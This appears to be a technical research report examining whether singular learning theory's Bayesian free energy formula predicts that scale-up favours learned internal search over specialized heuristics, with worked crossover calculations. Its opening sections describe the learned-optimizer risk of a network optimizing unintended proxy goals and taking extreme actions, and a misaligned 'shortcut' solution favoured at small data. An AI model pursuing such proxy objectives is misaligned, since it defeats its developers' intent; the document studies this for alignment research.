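# Does Bayesian free energy predict that large-scale training favours general-purpose optimizers?

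## The claim and the quantities it uses

Singular learning theory is a theory of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed over the past two decades. It covers models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings compute the same function. Its central formula compares kinds of trained network by how well they fit the data and how much of the parameter space they occupy. The formula seems to support the prediction that, in large-scale training with enough data, one general procedure, perhaps a search over possible actions, will replace a network's collection of special-purpose rules.

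### Search, heuristics and general mechanisms

Suppose two neural networks solve mazes in different ways. The first has a separate rule for each kind of maze in its training data. For example, it follows the left-hand wall in mazes with long corridors, and if the exit is at the top right, it moves up where it can and right where it cannot. The second network uses the same procedure in every maze. At each junction, it computes where the available moves would lead a few steps on, scores those positions by how close they are to the exit, and outputs the move with the best score. The two networks may escape the training mazes equally often. In a new kind of maze, the first has no suitable rule, but the second can still use its procedure.

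The second network performs internal search, meaning that it generates candidate actions or answers, evaluates them against a criterion and selects one. Each rule in the first network is a specialized heuristic, a learned rule that gives good outputs on one kind of input without comparing alternatives. A general mechanism is a single computation that serves many kinds of input. Search is one example, but many general mechanisms don't involve search. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences of number pairs that follow a hidden linear rule plus noise. Such a network can approximate ridge regression, a textbook formula that estimates the rule from the pairs so far and works for any linear rule. Or it can store the rules that occurred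 in training and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs. If either solution resembles search, it is the second, which is specialized to the training rules but weighs stored candidates against evidence. A finding that training favours general mechanisms is therefore not enough to show that it favours search.

The contrast between search and heuristics goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle, but the cap's designer did the optimizing, not the cap.

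A network that searches raises two safety worries. It may optimize where its builders never intended it to, and take extreme actions as a result. Its search criterion may also match the training objective only on the training data. For example, if the goal is to reach a door and every door in training is red, a network that scores positions by how close they are to red things will steer competently to the wrong object once the doors are blue.

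Hubinger and colleagues gave two main reasons why training might produce search, and both matter here because neither of them is about the amount of data. One concerns task diversity. Suppose the training environment contains M distinct tasks, each needing its own policy. Training supplies P bits of optimization in total, where one bit halves the space of remaining policies. Building a network that performs x bits of search on each task uses up f(x) of them, and the rest is spread over the M tasks. Each task then receives

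(P − f(x))/M + x

bits. This is largest where f′(x) = M, that is, where one more bit of search costs M bits of training to build. If search gets steadily dearer to build, more tasks mean more search. It is a toy model, as its inventors say, and it treats the tasks as having nothing in common for a heuristic to exploit.

Their other reason is compression. A path-finding algorithm is shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze, so a training process that selects for short programs might produce a solver of all mazes from a training set that contains only one. They also saw an opposing pressure. Search takes time to run, so a penalty on running time favours heuristics that training has worked out in advance.

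One argument depends on the number of tasks and the other on description length. Neither uses the number of training samples, n, which does appear in singular learning theory's formula. This makes the theory attractive to anyone who wants a prediction about scale.

### Loss, posterior and free energy

The symbol w stands for the list of a network's parameters. The loss L(w) is the average of −ln p over the data distribution, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct output. Lₙ(w) is the same average over the n training samples. For a language model, it is the next-token loss. The prior φ(w) is a probability distribution over parameters before any data come in. A common choice is an independent Gaussian for each weight, which resembles the random values that training starts from.

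Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density at each w by exp(−n Lₙ(w)) and rescales the result so that it sums to one. That is the posterior, the distribution over parameters after n samples. The probability of any single w is of little interest, since countless neighbouring settings do nearly the same thing. The useful unit is a solution, meaning a region U of parameter space around a local minimum of the loss, whose networks compute their outputs in much the same way. Its total weight before rescaling is

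Zₙ(U) = ∫ exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, with the integral taken over U,

and its free energy is Fₙ(U) = −log Zₙ(U). The name comes from physics, where the same expression describes the balance between energy and disorder.

Lower free energy means higher posterior probability, and the difference in free energy between two solutions determines their relative odds. If one solution's free energy is 10 units lower than another's, its posterior odds against the other are e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. A region can have low free energy because its networks fit the data well, or because it contains very many networks that fit nearly as well as its best one.

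### Degeneracy and the local learning coefficient

That second route depends on degeneracy, the extent to which parameters near a solution can change without changing its loss. To measure it, start at a local minimum w* and draw a ball around it small enough that no point inside has a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the points in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than a tolerance ε. As ε shrinks towards zero,

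V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Watanabe established this law for the whole parameter space, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to the neighbourhood of one solution. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The whole number m, the multiplicity, adds a slowly growing logarithmic factor when it exceeds 1, and c is a constant. A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so the solution is highly degenerate. When m = 1, halving an already small tolerance makes the set 2^λ times smaller, so picking it out takes λ more bits.

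Networks with two parameters are enough to show all of this. Suppose w₁ and w₂ each range from −1 to 1, giving a square of area 4, and the loss has its minimum of zero at the origin.

In the quadratic bowl L = w₁² + w₂², the points with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. A steeper bowl has a smaller disc, but its area is still proportional to ε, so steepness changes c but not λ.

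In the valley L = w₁², the second parameter does not affect the loss. The points with loss below ε form a strip of width 2√ε and length 2. Its area is 4√ε, so λ = 1/2.

The quartic L = w₁²w₂² is zero along both axes, so changing either weight alone from the origin leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. The loss is below ε when |w₁w₂| < √ε, and the part of the square where this holds has area 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The exponent is 1/2, as in the valley, but the extra logarithm makes m = 2.

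Lau and colleagues use a still flatter example, w₁²w₂⁴, whose exponent is 1/4.

| Loss | Area with loss below ε | λ | m | Area at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| w₁² | 4√ε | 1/2 | 1 | 0.04 |
| w₁²w₂² | 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)) | 1/2 | 2 | 0.22 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε | 1/4 | 1 | 0.76 |

All four losses have the same minimum value, but the volume of parameter space within this tolerance of the minimum is more than two thousand times as large for the last loss as for the first. Curvature, the usual measure of how flat a minimum is, is the same for the last two losses at the origin, because all their second derivatives are zero there.

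In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview with Filan, the mathematician Daniel Murfet gave a rule for simple cases. If the loss near a minimum looks like a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares. For example, a model with ten parameters, eight of which affect the loss, has λ = 4. In classical statistics every parameter matters, so λ is always half the parameter count and needs no separate name. The rule doesn't hold for neural networks, whose λ has no fixed relation to the number of parameters.

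The exponent λ also depends on the data. Lau and colleagues point out that it describes the loss surface, and a different data distribution produces a different surface. The same weights can therefore have one λ on simple mazes and another on hard ones, so no answer to whether search or a set of heuristics has the lower λ can hold for all training data.

### Watanabe's formula

Volume matters for the posterior because n samples can tell networks apart only down to a certain precision. If a network's loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n, the factor exp(−n Lₙ(w)) all but wipes it out. If the excess is well below 1/n, the network keeps nearly its full weight. The weight of a solution is then roughly the prior density near w*, times exp(−n Lₙ(w*)), times the volume V(1/n). Putting 1/n into the volume law and taking minus the logarithm gives the formula that Watanabe proved:

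F = nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + constant,

where L stands for Lₙ(w*), the training loss at the solution.

The first term, nL, is the misfit summed over all the samples. The second grows with the amount of data because more data require a finer setting of the parameters, and λ measures how quickly this shrinks the volume of suitable parameters. The third slightly lowers the total for solutions like the crossing valleys, whose volume is larger than the exponent alone implies. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) interprets the second and third terms through data compression. A data set can be sent by first sending a network and then encoding the data with that network's predictions. If the network can represent the true distribution exactly, a suitable code exceeds the ideal length by λ log n − (m−1) log log n, plus a bounded amount.

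The constant term contains the parts that do not grow with n: the prior weight of the region, the factor c from the volume law, and a random part that depends on which samples were drawn. At a trillion samples, log n is only about 28 and log log n about 3.3, so a modest constant can outweigh the multiplicity term and a large one can be comparable to λ log n. Murfet told Filan that the constant had an influence at the sample sizes used in his own group's experiments.

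In the two-parameter square, n = 10,000 corresponds to the tolerance of 0.0001 in the table. At that tolerance, the valley has about 127 times the area of the bowl, so with equal loss and an even prior, the posterior odds are roughly 127 to 1 in favour of the valley. If the bowl's loss were lower by only 0.0005 per sample, the two would be about equally probable.

The formula holds for large n. It requires technical conditions on the model and the data, and it applies to a region only if w* is the most degenerate of the lowest-loss points in that region. It also describes an ideal Bayesian learner, but engineers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves a single w downhill in small noisy steps and never computes a posterior.

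### Measuring λ in a trained network

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues estimate λ by a kind of shaking test. Start from the trained parameters w* and let them wander, using gradient steps on small batches of data with random noise added, while a spring-like penalty pulls them back towards w*. Record the average loss along the way, subtract the loss at w*, and rescale:

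λ̂ = nβ(E[L] − L(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

Here L is the training loss, E[L] is its average as the parameters wander, and β is a setting that lets them wander further than they would under the true posterior. If the loss barely rises on average, most nearby parameter changes have little effect on it, and λ̂ is low. With a million samples, nβ is about 72,000, so an average rise of 0.001 gives a λ̂ of about 72.

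The rescaling by nβ follows from the volume law. If volume grows as ε^λ, the sampled parameters have excess loss ε with a frequency proportional to ε^(λ−1) exp(−nβε). The mean of that distribution is λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ recovers λ. Each squared term in the loss adds 1/(2nβ) to the average, so λ is 1 for the bowl, which has two such terms, and 1/2 for the valley, which has one. For real networks the sampling is approximate, and researchers can check it against exact values only in special cases, such as networks without nonlinearities.

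### The claim

This report examines the claim that, as the number of training samples n grows, the free energy of a solution built on a general mechanism, and on internal search in particular, falls below that of a solution made of specialized heuristics. The posterior therefore favours the general mechanism above a crossover sample size n*. According to the claim, networks trained by SGD make the same switch, and current language-model pretraining, or the reinforcement learning that follows it, uses enough data to cause it.

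No author appears to have published the claim in this form. It has to be assembled from work on learned optimizers, which supplies the contrast between search and heuristics, and work on singular learning theory, which supplies n. The nearest published statement is in a position paper by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025). *You Are What You Eat* compares a simple, misaligned solution with a complex, aligned one that fits the training data better. It uses the free energy formula to show that the posterior can favour the simple solution at small n but must favour the complex one once n is large enough. The comparison does not mention search. Murfet came closer to discussing search when he suggested to Filan that reasoning and planning "might be patterns that are very deeply represented" in data, and that training may write deep patterns more firmly into a network. He offered this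 as a conjecture and did not give any free energies.

Researchers in the two literatures disagree about which solution is simpler. Hubinger and colleagues treat search as the compressed form of a complicated policy. Urdshals and colleagues lean the same way about general solutions as a whole, which they describe as needing few weights, while memorization needs many. But Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect the shortcut to be simpler, where the shortcut is a heuristic that meets the specification on most inputs but not all. The claim therefore has two versions. In one, search has the lower λ and is favoured for its degeneracy even if it fits the data no better. In the other, search has the higher λ and is favoured because it fits better. The difference matters because the formula multiplies a gap in loss by n but a gap in λ only by log n.

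## What the formula predicts when a general mechanism competes with heuristics

Take one region of parameter space whose networks rely on a general mechanism, and another whose networks rely on specialized heuristics. Each region has a training loss L, a local learning coefficient λ and a constant term c. If Δ stands for the general mechanism's value minus the heuristics' value, the two free energies differ by

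ΔF = nΔL + Δλ log n + Δc.

The multiplicity term is small enough to include in the constant. The general mechanism has higher posterior probability than the heuristics when ΔF is negative, and lower when ΔF is positive. The crossover n* is the sample size at which ΔF crosses zero. Losses are in nats per sample, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, solved this equation for a very small network, which compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. It stores each input as an arrow in the plane, and its solutions arrange the arrows in regular polygons. The pentagon represents five of the six inputs and has λ = 7. The hexagon represents all six, which lowers the loss by 0.02055, but its λ is 8.5. The constant is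 harder to work out. The researchers assumed that most of it comes from the prior, which penalizes large weights, and on that basis the hexagon's constant is higher by 2.75. The crossover is then the solution of

−0.02055 n + 1.5 log n + 2.75 = 0,

which is n* = 601. When they drew samples from the actual posterior, its preference passed from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700. Without the constant, the prediction would have been about 445, so the least understood of the three terms raises it by a third even in this tiny network.

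No one appears to have measured all three differences for search and heuristics in a large network. But we can work out the effect of more data from their signs alone.

| General mechanism's loss | General mechanism's λ | What the posterior prefers as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Higher | Heuristics, then the general mechanism |
| Equal | Lower | The general mechanism, though a worse constant can delay it |
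| Higher | Lower | The general mechanism, then heuristics |
| Lower | Lower | The general mechanism, though a worse constant can delay it |

If the general mechanism has a higher loss and a higher λ than the heuristics, the posterior can put more weight on it only at small n, and only because its free energy has a lower constant term.

### When the general mechanism has the lower loss

Suppose search predicts slightly better than the heuristics but needs more finely set parameters. With equal constants, the crossover comes where

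n / log n = Δλ / |ΔL|.

Above n = 3 the left side rises steadily, so once the formula favours search over the heuristics, more data never reverse the result. If Δλ is 10⁶, roughly the effect of two million extra parameters that each matter to the loss, and search's loss is lower by 10⁻⁴ nats per sample, the ratio is 10¹⁰ and n* is about 2.6 × 10¹¹. If the difference in loss is ten times smaller, n* rises to about 2.9 × 10¹². The constant matters little at this scale. Even a Δc of 10⁷ in favour of the heuristics raises the first n* only to 3.7 × 10¹¹.

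The formula supports this version of the claim best. It requires only that search fit the data better than the heuristics do, even if search isn't degenerate.

If search has a lower λ as well as a lower loss, there is no trade-off between fit and complexity. If its constant is also no worse, the posterior prefers search at every n for which the formula holds. Chen and colleagues point out that no transition can then occur, so the amount of data would not explain a switch from heuristics to search. A worse constant only delays the point at which the posterior prefers search. With |Δλ| = 40, |ΔL| = 10⁻⁴ and Δc = 1,000, that point comes at about four million samples.

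The closest published argument, by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, has the same form as the trade-off between loss and λ. They imagine that developers describe good behaviour in a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, and that aligned behaviour is the unique optimum under these documents. The shortcut is a simpler, misaligned network that follows a rough version of the rules and goes wrong only in edge cases. The complex, aligned solution has lower free energy than the shortcut once n/log n exceeds the gap in λ divided by the gap in loss, provided that the lower-order terms cancel.

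The posterior favours the shortcut up to a larger number of samples when the edge cases are rarer. If the shortcut's loss is one nat higher on one sample in a million, and the full set of rules adds 10⁶ to λ, the posterior starts to favour the full rules at about 3 × 10¹³ samples. If gradient descent moves through solutions in the same order as the posterior, training might reach the shortcut first and perhaps stay there. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that compressing a finished model, for example to run it on a phone, tends to sacrifice accuracy for simplicity, which makes the problem worse.

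This argument doesn't determine which of the two solutions searches. A planner with one crude goal could be the shortcut, in which case enough data would remove it. Alternatively, applying thousands of rules correctly might require search, and enough data would then produce a network that searches. The formula doesn't distinguish between these cases, because its only information about what a network computes is L, λ and c.

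### When the losses tie

Two networks can give the same outputs on all the training data but compute them differently. In the formula, they can then differ only in λ and c. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, states that among parameters that fit the true distribution exactly, the posterior share of those with the smallest λ grows with n. *Patterning* (2026) likewise treats λ as the quantity that determines which of several algorithms with equal loss the posterior favours.

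This result doesn't by itself predict a switch. With equal constants, the solution with the lower λ has the lower free energy at every n above 1, so the posterior never prefers the heuristics. A switch from heuristics to search requires search to start with a handicap in the constant, and it then happens at

log n* = Δc / |Δλ|.

Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about networks that first memorize and later move to a simpler solution with equal loss. The trade-off between loss and λ can't explain this transition, so any Bayesian explanation has to include the lower-order terms.

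The crossover n* grows exponentially with the ratio of Δc to |Δλ|, so halving the advantage in λ squares the amount of data required. If Δc is 1,000 and |Δλ| is 40, n* is about 7 × 10¹⁰. If |Δλ| is 20, n* is about 5 × 10²¹, which is far beyond any data set.

Between 10⁹ and 10¹³ samples, log n rises only from 20.7 to 29.9. A switch falls within that range only if Δc is between 20.7 and 29.9 times as large as |Δλ|. If the ratio is smaller, search displaces the heuristics before 10⁹ samples, and if it is larger, even 10¹³ samples are too few. Anyone who expects current training to cause the switch in this way therefore has to explain why the ratio would fall in such a narrow band, and it is hard to see why it would.

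The losses also have to match extremely closely. In the example with |Δλ| = 40, search is ahead by about 197 nats in total at 10¹³ samples, or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ nats per sample. If the heuristics' loss is lower than search's by more than this, the posterior puts more weight on the heuristics.

Sampling noise makes the requirement even stricter. Suppose the two solutions have the same expected loss but make slightly different predictions, so the difference in their losses has a standard deviation of 0.001 across samples. Over 10¹³ samples, the total difference has a standard deviation of about 3,200 nats, which is much larger than the 197. For λ to determine which solution is favoured, the two must give practically identical outputs on the training distribution.

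### When the heuristics have the lower loss

Heuristics may fit the training data better than a general mechanism does because they can exploit the data's peculiarities. In the linear regression task that Carroll and colleagues studied, for example, a network that has stored the training rules can predict the training distribution better than ridge regression does, as long as the number of rules, M, is finite.

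If the general mechanism also has the lower λ, and the constants are equal, the posterior concentrates on it at small n and on the heuristics once n/log n exceeds |Δλ|/ΔL. More data then leads to more specialization, which is the opposite of the claim. Raising M increases the number of samples needed for specialization, because it shrinks the gap in loss and, as Carroll and colleagues expect, raises the λ of the network that stores the rules. Enlarging a real training set usually adds both samples and kinds of task, which have opposite effects here.

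If the general mechanism has a higher constant as well as a higher loss, the posterior can favour it over only an intermediate range of sample sizes. Suppose its λ is lower by 100, its constant is higher by 2,000 and its loss is higher by 10⁻⁸ nats. The posterior then favours the heuristics up to about 5 × 10⁸ samples, the general mechanism from there to about 4.5 × 10¹⁰, and the heuristics again after that. A researcher who compared posteriors at 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ samples would find a switch to the general mechanism and might well expect it to last. If the constant were higher by more than about 2,200, with the other differences unchanged, the heuristics would have the lower free energy at every sample size.

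### What "costlier" could mean

An intuitive argument for the claim is that search carries a larger penalty than a heuristic but is more degenerate, so the posterior favours it only when there is enough data. Search may not have the lower λ, and even if it does, the argument depends on what the penalty is.

The argument works if the penalty for search is a constant, Δc. Search networks might occupy a smaller share of the prior than networks of heuristics. A Δc of 1,000 could mean that their share is smaller by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰, which is equivalent to needing another 1,443 bits to specify them. This could happen just because search needs larger weights. For a Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ, the approximation that Chen and colleagues use adds the sum of the squared weights, divided by 2σ², to the constant. If σ is 1, the sum has to be larger by 2,000 to produce a Δc of 1,000. If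 σ is 0.02, a difference of 0.8 is enough. The width of the prior alone can therefore greatly change Δc and move the crossover.

In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) separate a penalty of this type from one that grows with the data. They study the Solomonoff distribution, which gives a string of data higher probability when more short programs produce it. For a given statistical model, they build a single program that draws parameters from the prior and then generates data from them. They use this program to show that, under Watanabe's conditions, the Solomonoff code length of n samples is at most the first three terms of his formula plus a bounded amount.

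The bounded amount includes the length of the model's description. This length doesn't depend on the number of samples, while the λ term keeps growing with log n. The description covers the whole model, including its prior, so the result doesn't give a value of Δc for one solution inside a network. But it does show how something can have a long description and still have a low λ.

The argument reverses if search increases the loss. A network has a limited number of weights and layers, and if search uses some that would otherwise store facts, predictions that need those facts get worse. Summed over all the samples, the added loss soon outgrows search's advantage in degeneracy, so more data then make search less favoured.

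The formula has no term for running time, which is perhaps the most obvious disadvantage of search. Free energy depends on the prior and on the outputs that each setting of the parameters produces, not on how many steps the network takes to produce them. Running time can still matter indirectly, because a network with too few layers to finish its search will make worse predictions, and a training objective that penalizes each step makes the loss increase with running time. The penalty on running time that Hubinger and colleagues discussed would have to enter through an indirect effect like these.

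Extra running time can even lower λ. Murfet (2024), in *Simple versus Short*, considers computer programs whose symbols a machine may misread with a small probability ε, and treats these error probabilities as the parameters. If a single misreading of a symbol makes the answer wrong, the loss grows as ε² and the symbol contributes 1/2 to λ. If the program can tolerate one misreading, the loss grows at most as ε⁴ and the symbol contributes no more than 1/4. A program can gain this tolerance by running longer, repeating its computation several times and taking a majority vote. The voting instructions add symbols, so the total λ may not fall, and Murfet leaves open whether neural networks show a similar preference. The example still undermines the assumption that a Bayesian preference for simplicity must also be a preference for speed.

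### Mixtures, and the order of mechanisms

A network can contain both search and heuristics, and the formula applies to each addition separately. Suppose a heuristic raises λ by 50 and leaves the constant unchanged. To lower the free energy, it has to save about 1,040 nats in total over 10⁹ samples, or about 1,500 nats over 10¹³. If it saves one nat each time it is used, it has to be used on roughly one sample in a million in the smaller data set, but only one in seven billion in the larger.

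More data therefore make rarer heuristics worth having. Search can displace a heuristic if it does equally well on the same inputs, because the heuristic then doesn't reduce the loss any further. If search does worse, a large enough data set favours having both over having search alone. The posterior can move towards search without moving away from heuristics, and training would replace heuristics with search only if search made nearly all of them redundant.

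The formula doesn't fix the order in which mechanisms appear, either. If a list of solutions has equal λ, successively lower losses and successively higher constants, each solution overtakes the previous one at n = Δc/|ΔL|. The constants can be chosen to put these crossovers at any increasing series of sample sizes, so the posterior could pass from heuristics to search, then to a larger set of heuristics, then to a different form of search. In general, any phase diagram (a map of which solution prevails under which conditions) is possible.

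Chen and colleagues show that if the constants are equal, then in a series of transitions to lower loss and higher λ, each transition must reduce the loss by less per unit of λ than the one before. But this rule of diminishing returns applies to search and heuristics alike.

### Which term dominates at frontier scale

A large language-model pretraining corpus contains on the order of 10¹³ tokens, the words and word fragments that the model learns to predict. If each token counts as a sample, increasing λ by one raises the free energy as much as increasing the loss by log n/n, or about 3 × 10⁻¹² nats per sample. The table gives the loss gap that exactly offsets a given difference in λ when the constants are equal.

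| Difference in λ | Offsetting loss gap at 10⁹ samples | At 10¹¹ samples | At 10¹³ samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.00002 nats | 0.0000003 nats | 0.000000003 nats |
| 10⁶ | 0.02 nats | 0.0003 nats | 0.000003 nats |
| 10⁹ | 21 nats | 0.25 nats | 0.003 nats |

At 10¹³ samples, an advantage of a million in λ offsets a loss gap of at most three millionths of a nat per sample. Heuristics that predict better than search by more than this have lower free energy, however degenerate search is. At 10⁹ samples, the same advantage would offset a loss gap nearly seven thousand times as large.

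The λ term could still matter if the difference were in the billions. Levine notes that λ is at most half the number of parameters, so a difference that large is possible in a network with a trillion parameters. But a difference of 10⁹ corresponds to about two billion parameters that affect the loss in one solution but not in the other. That seems like a lot for a single search procedure, though perhaps less so for the huge collection of heuristics it would have to replace.

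These figures also depend on λ staying fixed as n grows. But the online essay *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* analyses a 256-parameter network whose measured λ keeps changing with n at any realistic data size.

Taken at face value, the formula implies that differences in loss outweigh differences in λ at frontier scale, unless the two solutions have almost exactly equal loss or differ enormously in λ. Evidence that search is more degenerate than heuristics would therefore give the claim little support without evidence that search fits the training data at least as well.

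## Whether internal search is more degenerate than a set of heuristics

One version of the claim requires search to have a lower λ than the heuristics it would replace. The usual reason for expecting this is that a planner stores one procedure, while a network of heuristics stores a rule for every kind of input. Singular learning theory can make this argument precise, but only under assumptions that real networks probably violate, and the result depends on the number of tasks, not the number of samples.

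### Counting tasks

Suppose the training data contain M tasks and the network handles each with its own heuristic. Suppose that no two heuristics share a parameter, that the prior treats their parameters as independent, and that the total loss is the sum of the losses on the separate tasks. Then exp(−nL) is a product with one factor for each heuristic, so the integral Z is also a product and the free energy −log Z is a sum. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, writes Watanabe's theorem as an expansion of log Z that contains the term −λ log n. Each heuristic contributes one such term, with its own LLC as λ, so the LLCs add.

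If each task has its own heuristic with λ = 5, the heuristics for M tasks have a total λ of 5M. If a shared mechanism has λ = 2,000 however many tasks it serves, it has the lower λ only when there are more than 400 tasks.

This comparison does not depend on the sample size n. With 100 tasks, the heuristics have λ = 500 whether there are a million samples or ten trillion, and if the losses tie, more data only shift the posterior further towards them. The shared mechanism has the lower λ only when there are more tasks. Similarly, in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, more search becomes worth building as the number of tasks M rises.

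In the full free energy, increasing n does lower the threshold slightly. If the tasks are equally common, only about n/M samples bear on each heuristic, so the heuristics together add 5M log(n/M) to the free energy instead of 5M log n. The difference, 5M log M, belongs to the constant term. With equal losses and otherwise equal constants, the posterior switches to the shared mechanism at about 577 tasks when n is 10⁹ and at about 505 when n is 10¹³.

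Rare tasks create a stronger link between n and M. A task that turns up once in 10¹¹ samples is probably absent from a data set of 10⁹, but occurs about a hundred times in one of 10¹³. The relevant M is the number of tasks common enough to justify a heuristic, and this number can grow with the size of the data set. The free energy formula does not determine how fast it grows, because that depends on which tasks the data contain. For example, M would never reach 400 if the training set kept repeating the same 100 tasks.

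The shared mechanism's λ also probably does not stay at 2,000. A planner that serves many tasks has to identify which task it faces and what counts as success. If this adds 3 to λ for each task, the shared mechanism has λ = 2,000 + 3M and the crossing moves to 1,000 tasks. If it adds 5 or more, there is no crossing. Distance to the exit works as the criterion for success in every maze, but a single criterion seems unlikely to be enough for a corpus that mixes chess, contracts and arithmetic.

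### Shared features, backups and chains of steps

Heuristics in a trained network probably share parameters. Suppose each heuristic has ten parameters that matter, eight of which are used to locate the exit. If each parameter adds a squared term to the loss, a single heuristic has λ = 5. If all the heuristics share those eight parameters, M heuristics, one per task, have 8 + 2M relevant parameters and λ = 4 + M. The planner with λ = 2,000 then has the lower λ only when there are more than 1,996 tasks.

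| Tasks (M) | Separate heuristics | Heuristics with shared features | Planner with one criterion | Planner with a criterion for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 104 | 2,000 | 2,300 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 404 | 2,000 | 3,200 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,004 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 10,004 | 2,000 | 32,000 |

So the economy argument supports sharing parameters, and search is only one way to do that. A network can also share most of its parameters without comparing alternatives, by computing rich common features and then applying a simple rule to them.

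Heuristics can also overlap, so that two of them cover the same input and either one is enough. As a simple model, let the excess loss K then be the product K₁K₂ instead of the sum. Lin defines λ as the smallest pole of the function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^(−z) φ(w) dw,

which is the smallest z at which the integral diverges. If K₁ and K₂ depend on different parameters, this integral is a product of two integrals, and it first diverges at the smaller of their two LLCs. Two heuristics with λ = 5 that must both work have λ = 10 together, but if either is enough, they have λ = 5. A backup is therefore free as far as λ is concerned. The surface w₁²w₂², with half the λ of the bowl w₁² + w₂², is the smallest case.

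Search looks more like the bowl. A planner has to generate moves, predict where they lead, score the results and compare the scores, and a fault at any stage can make the answer wrong. If the stages use separate parameters, their LLCs add. A standard transformer has different weights in each layer, so repeating a step ten times within one pass takes ten copies, and ten copies of a step with λ = 200 have a total λ of 2,000. A network that loops through the same weights needs only one copy.

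Errors compound in a loop, which raises the constant term of the free energy but doesn't change λ. If a small error in any weight grows tenfold by the end of the loop, the loss surface becomes a hundred times steeper in every relevant direction but is still quadratic. The constant rises by log 10, about 2.3, for each relevant parameter. For a planner with 4,000 relevant parameters, the total increase is about 9,200, which at 10¹³ samples is equivalent to raising λ by 308.

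Search can also tolerate small errors in its scores, because they don't change the final choice when the best move beats the runner-up by a wide margin. The parameters that produce the scores may therefore matter less than a simple count of them suggests.

Other general properties of networks don't give a clear answer. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network is more degenerate when its activations stay within a few dimensions. A planner that holds several candidates and their scores at once may need more dimensions than a single rule does, but a large set of rules may also need many. They also argue, without proof, that modular networks are likely to be more degenerate. But a planner with separate parts for proposing and scoring moves is modular, and so is a collection of independent heuristics.

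### Short programs and large volumes

The code-length theorem of Urdshals and colleagues concerns a different kind of code from the programs in Hubinger and colleagues' compression argument. Even if search has a shorter program than a set of heuristics, the theorem therefore doesn't imply that search has the lower λ.

In their construction, a sender and a receiver share the network's architecture. They agree on a finite grid of output distributions, fine enough that every distribution the network can produce lies within a tolerance ε of some grid point. The sender transmits the grid point nearest to the best fit, then encodes the data with it. The codeword for a grid point has length

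log(Vol(W) / V(ε)),

where Vol(W) is the volume of the whole parameter space and V(ε) is the volume of the parameters whose outputs come within ε of that grid point. A coarse grid gives short codewords but wastes up to about ε nats on each of the n samples. A grid much finer than 1/n lengthens the codeword without saving anything worthwhile on the data. The best tolerance is therefore proportional to 1/n, and λ log n is then the leading term of the codeword's length.

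A distribution has a short codeword here because many parameter settings produce it. The sender never writes down an algorithm. With λ = 2,000, the leading term of the codeword's length, λ log₂ n, is about 60,000 bits at n = 10⁹ samples and 86,000 bits at 10¹³. By comparison, a 500-character path-finding program takes 4,000 bits at any sample size.

The codeword also identifies a distribution, not the computation that produces it. A planner and a set of heuristics with identical outputs have the same codeword, and at large n its length depends mainly on whichever of them is more degenerate. We can't determine from the theorem which one is more degenerate.

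*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) leaves the step from a short program to a large volume as a conjecture. It proves that, for any predictor the network can represent, the total error of Bayesian learning is at most that predictor's error, plus a chosen tolerance, plus the logarithm of the ratio of the prior's volume to the volume of parameters that implement the predictor to within that tolerance. If short programs always had large volumes, a Bayesian network would therefore predict nearly as well as any short program that predicts well.

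Bushnaq expects this to fail for arbitrary architectures, since his definition of a network is broad enough to include a family of polynomials. It may hold for transformers that write out intermediate steps, because they can imitate a general-purpose computer with limited time and memory, but he found this harder to prove than he expected. It is even less likely to hold for search inside a single pass, because the network has only a fixed number of layers in which to run the program.

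### Error-correction at run time

Murfet's note on programs with misread symbols gives a positive reason to separate short code from low λ. The reasoning for one tolerated misreading extends to any number: if a program still gives the right answer after any s misreadings of a symbol, that symbol contributes at most 1/(2s+2) to λ. (Murfet states a looser bound, 1/(s+2), which is enough for his argument.)

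Tolerance of misreadings can outweigh a large difference in length. A program of 100 symbols has λ = 50 if any single misreading spoils the answer. A program of 300 symbols that still gives the right answer after any four misreadings has λ of at most 30.

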